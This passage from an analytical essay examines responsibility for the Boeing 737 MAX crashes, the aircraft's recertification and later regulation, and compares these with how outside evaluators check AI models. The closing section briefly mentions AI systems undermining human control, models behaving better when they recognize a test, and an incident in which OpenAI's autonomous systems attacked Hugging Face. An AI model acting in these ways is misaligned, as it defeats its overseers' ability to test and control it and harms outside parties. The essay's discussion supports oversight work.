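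Tracing requires only that someone was in a position to understand. Several people come close to meeting that standard, though probably nobody would meet one that required actual understanding. Teal could have asked which sensors MCAS used. The engineers at the June meeting could have run the failure in a simulator with a false vane reading and all the warnings that came with it. They seem to meet the condition as far as knowledge goes, but it is less clear that any of them regarded a false activation as their own responsibility. Teal relied on the specialists and the process, and the specialists relied on the pilots, but the pilots did not know that the function existed.

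The Ethiopian crash is much easier than the Lion Air crash to trace to people who knew enough to act. By early December 2018, three months before it happened, leaders at Boeing and the FAA had the means to understand MCAS and the authority to address the danger.

### Three accounts of control

The argument that nobody had adequate control is based on how badly scattered knowledge of MCAS was at both Boeing and the FAA. It explains how so many competent people could approve a dangerous function without anyone intending harm.

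Dispersed knowledge is a weak defense for Boeing because the company had arranged much of the dispersal itself. It decided who reported to whom, which documents the FAA saw and how its representatives could raise a concern. After the accidents, it moved all its engineers into a single reporting line under the chief engineer and placed the technical pilots in the same organization as the flight-test team. The Department of Justice counted both changes in Boeing's favor, but they also show that Boeing could have brought the knowledge together earlier.

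That objection leads to the second account, that Boeing had enough control and used it badly. Only Boeing could change the software, its files contained the main warnings, and it had a year between the redesign and certification to act on them.

The phrase "Boeing knew" is arguably misleading, because adding up everything in a company's files credits it with knowledge that no one there ever had. One employee may know that a vane can fail and another that a pilot took ten seconds to react, without anyone drawing the conclusion that follows from both facts. Hindsight makes the problem worse, because congressional staff searched the records for messages about MCAS after two crashes. A large aircraft program presumably produces many worried emails, most of them about problems that turn out to be harmless, but nobody has published a count of them.

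A partial remedy for hindsight bias is to use only what people wrote before October 29, 2018, and ask what it gave them reason to do at the time. Boeing's specification sheets and its engineers' emails of 2015 and 2016 were reason enough to test a false vane reading in the simulator, though nobody could have predicted a crash from them. The lack of hindsight excuses the failure to foresee the accidents more than the failure to run that test, and it hardly excuses what Boeing did after Lion Air 610.

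On the third account, the crews had enough control, because the cutout switches worked and one crew landed safely. The NTSB's view that the Ethiopian crew could have recovered partly supports this. But the switches gave pilots control only if they could recognize in time that they needed to use them. Hindsight also makes that recognition seem easier, because anyone who reads a timeline of flight 302 already knows that the vane was at fault and can ignore the other warnings. The pilots had to work that out with the stick shaker running.

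The second account is the best of the three, with a qualification for the first crash. Boeing as an organization had the power, information and time to prevent both accidents, but no single employee is known to have had all three before Lion Air 610. The first account is therefore right about individuals before that crash, though not about the company. After the crash, the FAA also had enough control to prevent a second accident, because it could ground the fleet without waiting for Boeing. The crews had some control, but much less than Boeing or the FAA.

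### The problem of many hands

When many people contribute to what an organization does, it can be hard to find anyone who is responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about public officials. Sometimes the only difficulty is that outsiders cannot tell who did what, and the emails that Congress obtained removed much of that difficulty for MCAS. But the problem can remain even when all the facts are known, if no individual's contribution was large or informed enough to make that person responsible for the outcome.

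Suppose five people each have an independent 30 percent chance of preventing an accident if they do their job properly. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 83 percent (1 − 0.7⁵) if all five do, and zero if none does. Yet no single person controls the outcome, since each acting alone would probably fail.

The example also shows why people may neglect a check without feeling that they have done much wrong. Someone who assumes that the other four are doing their jobs will calculate that his own check raises the chance of prevention by only 7 points, from 76 to 83 percent. If he knew that the others were making the same assumption and doing nothing, he would calculate that it raises the chance from 0 to 30 percent. Each person's check seems to matter less when there are more people to rely on, which makes it less likely that anyone will do one.

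People can still be to blame, because blame depends on what they did with the control they had, even if they had little. Forkner did not control the design but was still responsible for what he told the FAA about it. The mechanic in Denpasar had no influence over MCAS but was still responsible for testing the sensor he installed. FAA officials did not design the aircraft, but they could have asked what their own staff's risk estimate implied for the next few months. One party's blame also does not reduce another's, so if the mechanic skipped the test, that does not make Boeing's reliance on one vane any more excusable.

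Criminal law deals badly with a failure spread across many people because fraud requires somebody who knew the truth and meant to deceive. People who failed to ask questions or made honest misjudgments may have contributed more to the accidents than Forkner did, but they had committed no obvious crime. Forkner was much easier to charge because he had left a written record of when he learned about the redesign. His lawyers' complaint that he was a scapegoat therefore has some force, even if his conduct was wrong.

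### Engineers' duty to speak up

Engineering ethics starts with the duties of individual engineers. The code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers requires engineers to put public safety first. If someone overrules their judgment in circumstances that endanger life, they must notify their employer and any other appropriate authority. On this view, an engineer who sees a hazard has a duty to act on it even if they control only a small part of the design, and they are not fully excused because someone else made the decision.

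The harder question is how far the duty extends once colleagues have heard and rejected the concern. The philosopher Richard De George proposed well-known tests after studying the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire in rear-end collisions. By his tests, an engineer may go outside the company if the product threatens serious harm, he has told his superior, and he has exhausted the company's internal channels. He has a duty to do so only if he also has documents that would convince an impartial observer and good reason to think that speaking out will lead to the necessary change.

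The representative who raised both MCAS faults in 2016 clearly met only some of these tests. The potential harm was serious, and Boeing's engineers had heard the concern. But the representative had not obviously exhausted the internal channels, and the available evidence might not have convinced an outsider, since experienced engineers and pilots had looked at the same facts and judged the effect small. By De George's standard, the representative probably had no duty to go to the press or to Congress.

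Reporting a safety concern to the FAA should be an ordinary part of an authorized representative's job, so De George's tests are too strict for it. Boeing's procedures and the pressure on its representatives made even this step difficult.

De George warned against expecting engineers to be moral heroes, and a safety system that depends on them will fail whenever there are none. The duties that would have helped most with MCAS were modest, such as recording the reasoning about a failed vane in the certification documents or telling the FAA about the test pilot's slow response. Managers had a matching duty to ask questions, and could have done so without risking their jobs.

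## Repairing the aircraft and its certification, 2019 to 2026

The 737 MAX was grounded in the United States for 20 months. During the repair, the FAA itself did the work it had largely left to Boeing in the original certification. More than 40 FAA staff worked full time on the review, which took over 60,000 hours, and the agency delegated none of the findings on the new MCAS software. In November 2020, the FAA published a list of seven problems with the original aircraft and the change it required for each.

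### The new software

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| One bad vane could activate MCAS | The software compares both vanes and shuts MCAS down if they disagree |
| Any use of the trim switches let MCAS start again | MCAS can act only once each time the angle of attack becomes high |
| Repeated movements could overpower the elevators | MCAS shuts down while the pilots can still control the nose with the column alone |
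| Crews could not manage the stabilizer and the other warnings together | Eight new or revised checklists, and new training |
| The AOA Disagree alert did not work on most aircraft | The alert works on every aircraft |
| A rare computer fault could also move the stabilizer | Each flight control computer checks the other's trim commands |
| A miscalibrated sensor passed its repair and installation | A second check after repairs, and a test of both vanes before each aircraft returned to service |

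MCAS now shuts down for the rest of the flight if the readings from the two angle-of-attack vanes differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, and a caution light comes on to alert the crew. Boeing chose that limit because sensor tolerances and uneven airflow around the nose can produce smaller differences on an aircraft with no fault. The Lion Air vane was wrong by 21 degrees, and the readings on the Ethiopian flight were about 60 degrees apart, so either fault would have shut down the revised MCAS.

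When the two readings differ by less than the limit, the software takes the middle value of the left reading, the right reading and its own previous result. Suppose the previous result is 3 degrees, the left vane reads a steady 4, and a fault makes the right vane swing between 8 and 1. The middle of 3, 4 and 8 is 4, and the middle of 4, 4 and 1 is also 4, so the swings have no effect on MCAS. A steady error of less than 5.5 degrees can still affect MCAS. The FAA tested that case and found the aircraft safe.

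The trim switches no longer reset MCAS. If a pilot trims while MCAS is moving the stabilizer, MCAS pauses and can then move it only by what remains of its 2.5-degree limit. The limit resets only when the angle of attack falls and rises again. MCAS also starts only if the angle rises past the threshold after the flaps are up and the autopilot is off. In both accidents the bad vane was reading high before the flaps came up, so this rule alone would probably have kept MCAS from starting.

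A vane that swung between high and low readings could still set off one activation after another, so the software caps the stabilizer's total movement. It compares the stabilizer's current position with its position at the first activation, and shuts MCAS down while the elevators can still hold the aircraft level. The FAA does not expect the cap ever to be needed.

The cross-check between computers removes a hazard that played no part in either crash. Boeing and the FAA found the hazard when they widened their review from MCAS to the whole system that moves the stabilizer. Each computer now calculates what the other's trim command should be, and takes over if the two disagree for a total of one second. The wider review also found that some of the stabilizer's wires ran too close together, which violated a 2007 rule that had applied to the MAX from the start.

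### Objections to two sensors

The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), which made these changes mandatory, includes the agency's replies to about 230 public comments. Families of the Ethiopian victims and the British pilots' union wanted at least three sources of angle-of-attack data. With only two, the software can detect that one is wrong but not which, whereas a third could allow it to ignore the one that disagrees and keep MCAS working.

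The FAA replied that MCAS does not have to keep working, because an aircraft without it is still safe to fly and land. This is a good answer for MCAS, but the false reading on flight 302 also set off the stick shaker, corrupted the airspeed and altitude displays and gave the autopilot false data. A third source would help mainly with these other effects, which shutting down MCAS does not fix and the FAA's reply did not address.

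Some commenters noticed that MCAS can still run on one vane. If the computers detect an electrical fault in one vane's circuit, they use only the other vane for the rest of the flight. A false activation would then require a second, different fault on the same flight. Assuming again that each vane fails independently on one flight in 100,000, and that half of those failures produce readings that are too high, the chance of this on any flight is at most 2 × 1/100,000 × 1/200,000, or 1 in 10 billion. Even then, MCAS would act only once, and the pilots could counter it with the column.

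The FAA also refused to add a light or voice message announcing that MCAS was operating. It argued that pilots can see and hear the trim wheel turn, and that another signal could distract them near a stall. In 2018, pilots had to notice a malfunction from the turning wheel, which was a poor clue. That weakness matters much less now because MCAS turns off when the vanes' readings disagree.

### Removing the need for a quick response

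In an August 2020 draft, the FAA required that crews have "the means to recognize and respond to" unwanted stabilizer movement after a vane failed. By November it had replaced this with a stricter requirement that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system, safe flight must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. The draft had applied that standard only to the rare computer fault.

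This was probably the most important change in the repair, because the original safety case depended on pilots responding within seconds. The FAA had relied on the same assumption after the first crash. In its final review, it explains that the Lion Air flight of October 28, 2018, had led it to conclude that "an average crew with no prior awareness" could diagnose and handle the failure. One flight was weak evidence for that conclusion, especially since there was a third pilot in the cockpit.

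Pilots still have procedures to follow, and the new ones correct several faults in the old ones. The runaway-stabilizer checklist now covers movement that is inappropriate for the conditions as well as continuous movement, so a pause need not mislead the crew. The steps pilots must memorize now include controlling airspeed with the throttles and using electric trim to reduce the force needed to hold the control column, both of which the crew of flight 302 had needed to do. The alerts for disagreeing vanes and disagreeing airspeeds now lead to the unreliable-airspeed checklist, as does the altitude alert when it appears with the airspeed alert. In 2019 a crew facing several alerts first had to decide which procedure to use.

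Regulators from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union tested the procedures and training with airline crews of varied experience, finishing at London's Gatwick Airport in September 2020. They concluded that every airline pilot needed ground instruction and a session in a full-flight simulator before flying the repaired MAX. In the simulator, pilots experience an MCAS activation near a stall, trim by hand after a runaway stabilizer, and deal with a false angle-of-attack reading during takeoff, none of which the original course had included.

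### What Europe and Canada added

Before the accidents, many regulators largely accepted the FAA's judgment of Boeing aircraft. Afterward, several did their own reviews. Transport Canada (2021) spent more than 15,000 hours on the MAX and issued a separate order on crew training. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wrote its own directive, *AD 2021-0039* (2021), instead of adopting the FAA's.

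The software was the same everywhere, and regulators disagreed mainly about the stick shaker, which ran for almost the whole of both accident flights. Transport Canada's *Government of Canada introduces additional requirements to allow for the return* (2021) calls it "loud and intrusive" and explains that Canadian captains may disable it when a failed sensor has set it off. They do this by pulling a circuit breaker, and ch-aviation (2021) reported that Canada required colored caps to make the right breakers easy to find. EASA also allowed crews to disable the stick shaker this way. Silencing a stall warning is risky if the crew has misjudged which reading is false, but a warning that never stops is useless and makes every other task in the cockpit harder.

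EASA also barred the MAX from a type of precision approach in which aircraft follow a narrow path past hills or other obstacles. EASA (2021) was concerned that a failure could leave the crew unable to stay within the permitted distance of that path. According to Engineering News' *European Union aviation regulator has cleared Boeing 737 MAX to return*, EASA said Boeing had also agreed "at our insistence" to make the aircraft safer still in the medium term.

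### The 2020 Act

In December 2020, a month after the FAA cleared the MAX, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Much of it addresses specific problems with MCAS.

Manufacturers must now give the FAA details of any system that can move an aircraft's flight controls without a pilot's command, including the ways it can fail. They must also disclose any handling problem that they correct with software, and any failure that they expect to be hazardous or catastrophic. Pilots' manuals must describe these automatic systems and explain how to respond when they malfunction. Calling MCAS part of the speed trim function would not have exempted Boeing from the first duty, which depends on what a system does. The duty to disclose dangerous failures is easier to avoid because it depends on the manufacturer's own rating. Boeing had rated a false activation of MCAS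 in ordinary flight as only major, which is less severe than hazardous.

The Act also directs the FAA to require that safety assessments use realistic pilot response times and be updated after significant design changes. The agency may not delegate findings on a critical design feature until it has checked the assumptions about human behavior behind them. On the original MAX, this would have brought the assumed four-second pilot response to the attention of FAA staff. They might still have accepted it, since the figure came from the agency's own guidance. Reviewing an assumption helps only if the reviewers have better evidence, such as trials with ordinary airline crews.

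A third group of provisions protects authorized representatives. The FAA must now approve each new representative at a large manufacturer; previously it only supervised the company's choice. Companies may not interfere with representatives' work or stop them from consulting the agency. Boeing used to require representatives to try to settle concerns inside the company first, which is now illegal. However, a representative who believes that colleagues have answered a question still has no reason to call the FAA.

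### The expert panel and the door plug

The Act required an outside panel to examine the safety culture of manufacturers with delegated powers. The panel reported on Boeing in February 2024, after reading more than 4,000 pages of company documents and interviewing over 250 people. It found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees on safety, and confusion about how to report concerns. Boeing had changed how it managed its authorized representatives, which made interference less likely, but the panel thought managers could still retaliate through pay and the order of layoffs.

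Five years after the Lion Air crash, the law protected representatives better than their company's arrangements did. The panel identified opportunities for retaliation, which does not show that any occurred. But people who fear for their salaries may keep quiet even if nobody punishes them.

While the panel was finishing its work, Boeing had another serious accident. On January 5, 2024, a door plug, which fills an unused doorway, blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 minutes after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The NTSB found that four bolts were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug to allow a repair and made no record of it, so nobody knew to inspect the work when the workers closed it again. The Lion Air captain's incomplete log entry had a similar effect. The NTSB blamed Boeing's training, guidance and supervision of its factory workers, and faulted the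 FAA's oversight.

The accident resulted from the way Boeing built the aircraft, not from MCAS or the MAX's design, which the regulator had spent years on.

### Who may approve each new aircraft

A type certificate approves a design, while an airworthiness certificate confirms that a single aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. The dispute over Boeing's delegated powers since 2019 has mostly concerned airworthiness certificates.

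Stricter inspection of individual aircraft might have caught the broken AOA Disagree alert, because the approved design required a working one. An inspector who knew what Boeing's engineers had discovered about it would have had grounds to refuse an aircraft its certificate. Inspection would not have stopped MCAS, because the dangerous software was part of the approved design.

The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019, and for the 787 in 2022 after production problems. Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) links the withdrawal to the door-plug accident, but the FAA was already issuing every MAX certificate itself by then. The FAA's main new restriction in 2024 was a limit on how many MAXs Boeing could build. In September 2025 the agency and Boeing began issuing certificates in alternate weeks. On July 17,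 2026, the FAA restored Boeing's full authority to issue them, effective July 20.

Boeing's representatives and FAA inspectors issued certificates in alternate weeks, so the FAA could compare their findings. The FAA said that over eight months, production quality findings were "comparable" whoever issued the certificates. If Boeing's representatives had been overlooking faults that FAA inspectors would catch, their weeks should have produced fewer findings.

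This is decent evidence about common faults but weak evidence about rare ones. Suppose Boeing and the FAA each certified 200 aircraft, and Boeing's representatives missed a dangerous defect on one aircraft in 500. The chance of no missed defects among Boeing's 200 aircraft is (499/500)²⁰⁰, or about 67 percent. Boeing's staff also knew that the FAA was comparing the results, so they had a reason to be careful that may not last.

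The door plug is a better argument for restoring the power. The FAA itself had certified the Alaska Airlines aircraft, and the missing bolts were hidden behind the cabin wall. Inspecting a finished aircraft reveals little about work that is already covered up. If Boeing handles the final paperwork, FAA inspectors can spend more time watching that work on the factory floor, as the agency argued when it began sharing the task with Boeing.

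But Boeing gets paid mainly when it delivers an aircraft, so any delay in signing the certificate delays the company's income, which puts pressure on the person who signs. This pressure is likely to grow as Boeing raises production to improve its finances. The expert panel's finding about retaliation applies here too, as does the DOT Office of Inspector General's 2024 criticism of how the FAA handles complaints of undue pressure in manufacturing.

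On balance, restoring Boeing's power to issue the certificates seems reasonable, since the FAA's years of issuing them did not prevent the door-plug accident. But the benefit depends on how the agency uses the inspectors this frees. It has promised to continue inspections and audits. If it moves those inspectors to other work or lets their posts lapse, the public will gain nothing from the change.

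### The MAX 7 and MAX 10

The FAA decides on new versions of the MAX through amended type certificates, which are separate from the power it restored in July. It certified the smallest version, the MAX 7, on August 3, 2026. Digital Journal's *US regulators grant long-awaited Boeing 737 MAX 7 certificate* (2026) attributes much of the delay to requirements Congress imposed after the crashes. The FAA certified the largest, the MAX 10, on October 20, after nearly 1,000 test flights. Boeing had 1,555 orders for it and expected to begin deliveries within months.

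*FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) describes the MAX 10 as the first airliner certified under the full requirements of the 2020 Act, but Congress had already relaxed one of those requirements. The Act originally barred the FAA from certifying an airliner after December 2022 unless it had a modern crew-alerting system. Neither the MAX 7 nor the MAX 10 had one, and neither was ready by the deadline. Congress limited the rule that month to designs submitted after the Act became law, which exempted both aircraft.

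Boeing had argued that a different alerting system on two versions would confuse pilots who flew the whole family. The argument has some merit, since airlines do move crews between versions. But Boeing had used much the same argument to defend Level B training, and it would always be a reason to keep the older equipment. Because of the exemption, new 737s will probably fly for decades without a modern alerting system.

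In exchange, Congress asked for two safety features. One is a synthetic angle-of-attack system, which calculates the angle from other data to provide a third source to compare with the vanes. The other lets pilots silence false stall and overspeed warnings. The British pilots and the Ethiopian families had asked the FAA for a third source in 2020, and Canada and Europe had already let pilots silence the stick shaker. Aviation Week's *New Federal Law Mandates Safety System Upgrades For 737 MAX* reported that Boeing must pay to install both features on aircraft already in service.

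The FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) sets out two deadlines for these changes, both counted from the certification of the MAX 10. They now fall in October 2027 for newly built aircraft and October 2029 for the rest of the fleet, almost 11 years after the Lion Air crash. Until an older MAX has the new equipment, one broken vane can still start the stick shaker during takeoff, although it can no longer make MCAS push the nose down.

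## Checks on AI models by their developers and outside evaluators

Boeing paid its authorized representatives, but they exercised a power that belonged to the FAA. Most people who check AI models have no such power. Some assess their own employer's product under a law that lets the company attest to its own compliance. Others work for outside organizations that the company invites. Three arrangements cover both kinds: the European Union's AI Act; the access that Anthropic, developer of the Claude models, gives to METR, a nonprofit evaluator; and a pilot program at OpenAI, developer of ChatGPT, with four outside organizations, including the nonprofit Transluce.

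| Checker | Who employs and pays them | What they see | Can they publish? | Whom they can alert | Can they stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing's representative | Boeing | The design and the evidence for it | No | Boeing's delegated organization, then the FAA | By withholding approval for the FAA |
| Company staff under the AI Act | The company | Whatever the company gives them | Only the company's declaration that it complies | National authorities, with whistleblower protection | Only if managers agree |
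| Outside body under the AI Act | An independent organization, for a fee from the company | Documents and data, and the model itself if necessary | No | The authority that approved it | Yes, by refusing a certificate |
| METR at Anthropic | METR, with no payment from Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see | Yes, with redactions | Anthropic and the public | No |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce, with no payment from OpenAI | A few models and selected tests and records | Yes, with redactions, on released models only | A safety committee of the board | No, but the committee can |

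### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems. These include AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products and AI used for listed sensitive purposes such as hiring, credit scoring, policing and border control.

For most purposes on the list, the provider (the company that puts the system on the market under its own name) does its own assessment, and no outside review is required before it declares that the system complies. Its staff check the technical documents, the quality controls and the plan for monitoring the system after sale against the Act's requirements. The company then signs the declaration.

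The provider of a biometric system, such as software that identifies faces in a crowd, may assess the system itself only if it has fully applied official European standards or specifications. Otherwise it must use a notified body, an independent organization that a national authority has approved to do such assessments. AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device, is assessed under the rules for that product, which often already require a notified body.

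A provider can also decide that its system is not high-risk even though its purpose is on the list, for example because the system performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must write down its reasons. Boeing's employees made a similar choice when they described MCAS as part of the speed trim function.

Self-assessment under the EU AI Act differs from the FAA's delegation because the EU usually requires no government approval before sale, so it has no approval work to delegate. It relies on authorities that can inspect a system later and order it off the market.

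None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The duties for the listed purposes were due to take effect in August 2026, but that year the EU postponed them to December 2, 2027. It postponed the duties for AI in regulated products to August 2, 2028. Bans on a few practices have applied since February 2025, and most rules on telling people they are dealing with AI have applied since August 2026.

The duties that matter most for companies like Anthropic and OpenAI are those for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can have independent experts test a model, demand that the developer restrict or withdraw it in Europe, and fine a developer that refuses. However, developers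 do not need the Commission's permission to release a model.

### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic published the first terms a month later in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It said some safety evidence could help criminals or competitors, so it would show this evidence to evaluators and have them publish their reasoned conclusions.

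*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, gives the fullest account of the access Anthropic gave six employees of METR, an outside evaluator. They received company equipment and office space, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. The team cannot see customer data or legally privileged material, and needs special approval to see how the models are built internally. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in categories fixed in advance, and it makes the final decision on what falls into them. METR may say publicly how much access it actually had.

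METR does not accept payment for this work, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies give it free use of their models. It also refuses donations from employees of leading AI companies. Its staff are therefore much more financially independent than Boeing's representatives were. Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is less independent because Anthropic pays for it. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself thought pooled or government money would be better.

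Independence also depends on personal ties. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would disqualify many such people, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. He wrote this a month before the October terms, which removed Anthropic's veto. But Anthropic offered those terms voluntarily, and no law requires it to offer them again.

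METR's published reviews are the best evidence of whether it is willing to criticize Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report concluding that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence in the report inadequate. For example, Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no." In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the risk that models would act against their developer's wishes. Anthropic could still have vetoed this review under the earlier terms, but it redacted nothing. According to 春夏冬, the reviewers agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe rather than because the safeguards were good.

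In a third, less reassuring case, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, but the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is broader than the fixed categories it had announced in October. METR could still give its main conclusions and describe what was missing. That is far better than what happened at Boeing, where nobody outside the company knew what its hazard analyses left out. But readers have to trust METR's judgment of evidence they cannot see.

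### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. Two months later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company named its assessors as METR, Transluce, Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, and Goodfire, which examines how models work internally.

Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether OpenAI's training encourages models to undermine human control, and whether anyone would notice. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and its role looks more like contract work to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). He considers the four evaluators well chosen but concludes that the program falls short of Altman's promise.

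*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the outside assessor Transluce, describes Transluce's access at OpenAI as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant each request for more access, though Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The six-week pilot includes at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, and Transluce cannot publish its results on that model.

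Critics of the program focused on conversations with employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to staff, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

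This restriction resembles Boeing's old rules on representatives' contact with the FAA, and it is most likely to deter the people with the most to report. An assessor would want evidence like the email in which a Boeing engineer asked about a single failed sensor, but its author might not have wanted to discuss it with the company present. Apollo also cannot publish information it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

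Even so, the terms are better than those of a year earlier. The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required assessors to get written approval before publishing anything. OpenAI can now request redactions, but Apollo says OpenAI can't request them merely because a finding is unfavorable.

### Independence and a line to an authority

The MCAS accidents suggest that a checker needs both independence from the company and direct access to someone who can stop the product. The representative who raised the main faults in MCAS in 2016 had too little of either. The outside AI evaluators METR and Transluce are more independent than that representative was, but they have less authority behind them.

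Under METR's terms, the representative could have published the fact that MCAS relied on one vane. Boeing might have removed that detail as confidential, but he could still have said that it had removed something important to his conclusion. An FAA engineer who read that would have had reason to ask what was missing and the legal power to insist on an answer. A similar statement about an AI model might reach the European Commission, which could make a similar demand. In the United States, no regulator has to approve the model, so the warning would work mainly through public pressure and the company's own conscience.

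Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. It can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee, which OpenAI said in 2024 could delay a release. A Boeing representative would have benefited from a similar channel to Boeing's board, which could have overruled the managers of the MAX program. But the committee belongs to the organization whose product it is judging, and it is a poor substitute for a regulator if the foundation's board wants the release.

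Publication is also slow. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors disclose them. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but less so when people are already in danger, as passengers were after Lion Air 610. A good agreement would let assessors warn a public authority immediately and publish the details later.

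### When a changed model needs new tests

Boeing redesigned MCAS without updating its preliminary safety assessment. Developers should reassess a system when they change what it can do. This applies even more strongly to AI because developers change models so often, but it is hard to decide which changes require a new assessment.

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification," meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. Changes that a system makes by learning in use do not count if the provider described them in advance. The 2016 redesign of MCAS would seem to qualify easily as a substantial modification. But somebody at Boeing would have had to recognize that it affected compliance, and the company's re-evaluation had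 left the hazard rating unchanged.

AI developers have tried more measurable tests. Anthropic's safety policy of October 2024 called for a full assessment when a model had at least four times the effective computing power of the last one assessed, or after six months' worth of further improvements. Effective computing power counts better training methods as well as more hardware. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 covered every new leading model the company planned to release, and existing models if the company significantly changed their conditions of use. It covered a minor update only if the update made the model unexpectedly more capable. This rule is partly circular, because a company has to test an update to find out whether it has unexpected effects.

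Numbers like these also don't measure changes outside the model. An AI agent combines a model with software, called a harness, that lets it use tools and carry out tasks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a warning from Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, that a weaker model with a better harness could outperform a stronger one. An agent that drafts payments for a person to approve also becomes much more dangerous if it gains permission to send them, even if its model stays the same. Similarly, a faulty reading from one of the 737's angle-of-attack vanes became more dangerous once MCAS could push the plane's nose down in response to it.

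The European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, handles this better. Developers that sign it, including Anthropic and OpenAI, agree to update a model's risk report when the model's abilities change materially, including through new tools or more computing time for each answer, though the developers still judge which changes are material.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows how hard that judgment can be. METR agreed with Anthropic that its models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. The two organizations had looked at much of the same evidence. If a threshold triggers new precautions, a company that wants to avoid them has a reason to see the evidence as falling short, much as Boeing had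 a reason to see a false activation as a "major" failure rather than a "hazardous" one.

METR published that review on November 5, 113 days after the date it concerned. Developers release models every few months, so a thorough assessment can be out of date when it appears. One answer is to assess the company on a regular schedule as well as each new model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* took this approach, examining the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over a single month. Regular checks help when a developer doesn't notice that a change matters, but a dangerous change made just after one check may go unexamined until the next, so it is also useful to assess each new model.

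### Whether aviation is a good model

People who want safer AI look to aviation because it became very safe through testing, independent investigation and regulators who could withhold approval. In a June 2025 New York Times essay, Amodei compared stress tests of a model to an aircraft manufacturer's wind tunnel tests. He was arguing for laws that make companies disclose their tests, a much weaker requirement than type certification.

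A type certificate granted at release would fit AI badly. An airliner's approved design stays largely the same for years, and passengers do not board it before the regulator has approved it, whereas AI companies use new models internally while still developing them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished version could not have caught an incident earlier that year, in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

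An airliner has one main purpose, while the same AI model may write software, advise patients and help run a business. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists who are skeptical of predictions of AI catastrophe, argue that a model often lacks the information needed to identify a harmful request, because the harm depends on the circumstances. They favor putting most defenses where people use AI. This is a good argument against certifying a model as safe for every use, but it is less persuasive about models that might deceive their developers or break into other systems, since these tendencies could cause harm in many uses.

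The most serious obstacle is measuring how often a model fails. If a model passes all of *n* independent tests, evaluators can be 95 percent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 10,000 passed tests, the true rate could still be about 1 in 3,300, which would mean about 30,000 failures a day at 100 million tasks a day. Showing that a model meets aviation's limit of one catastrophe in a billion would take about three billion such tests. A model might also recognize a test and behave better than usual.

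Aircraft makers cannot fly a billion hours before certification, so they calculate a system's failure rate from the known failure rates of its parts, assuming that separate parts rarely fail together. AI developers have no comparable figures for the parts of a model. Using a second copy of a model to check the first would help less than a second angle-of-attack vane did on the 737, because both copies have the same weaknesses.

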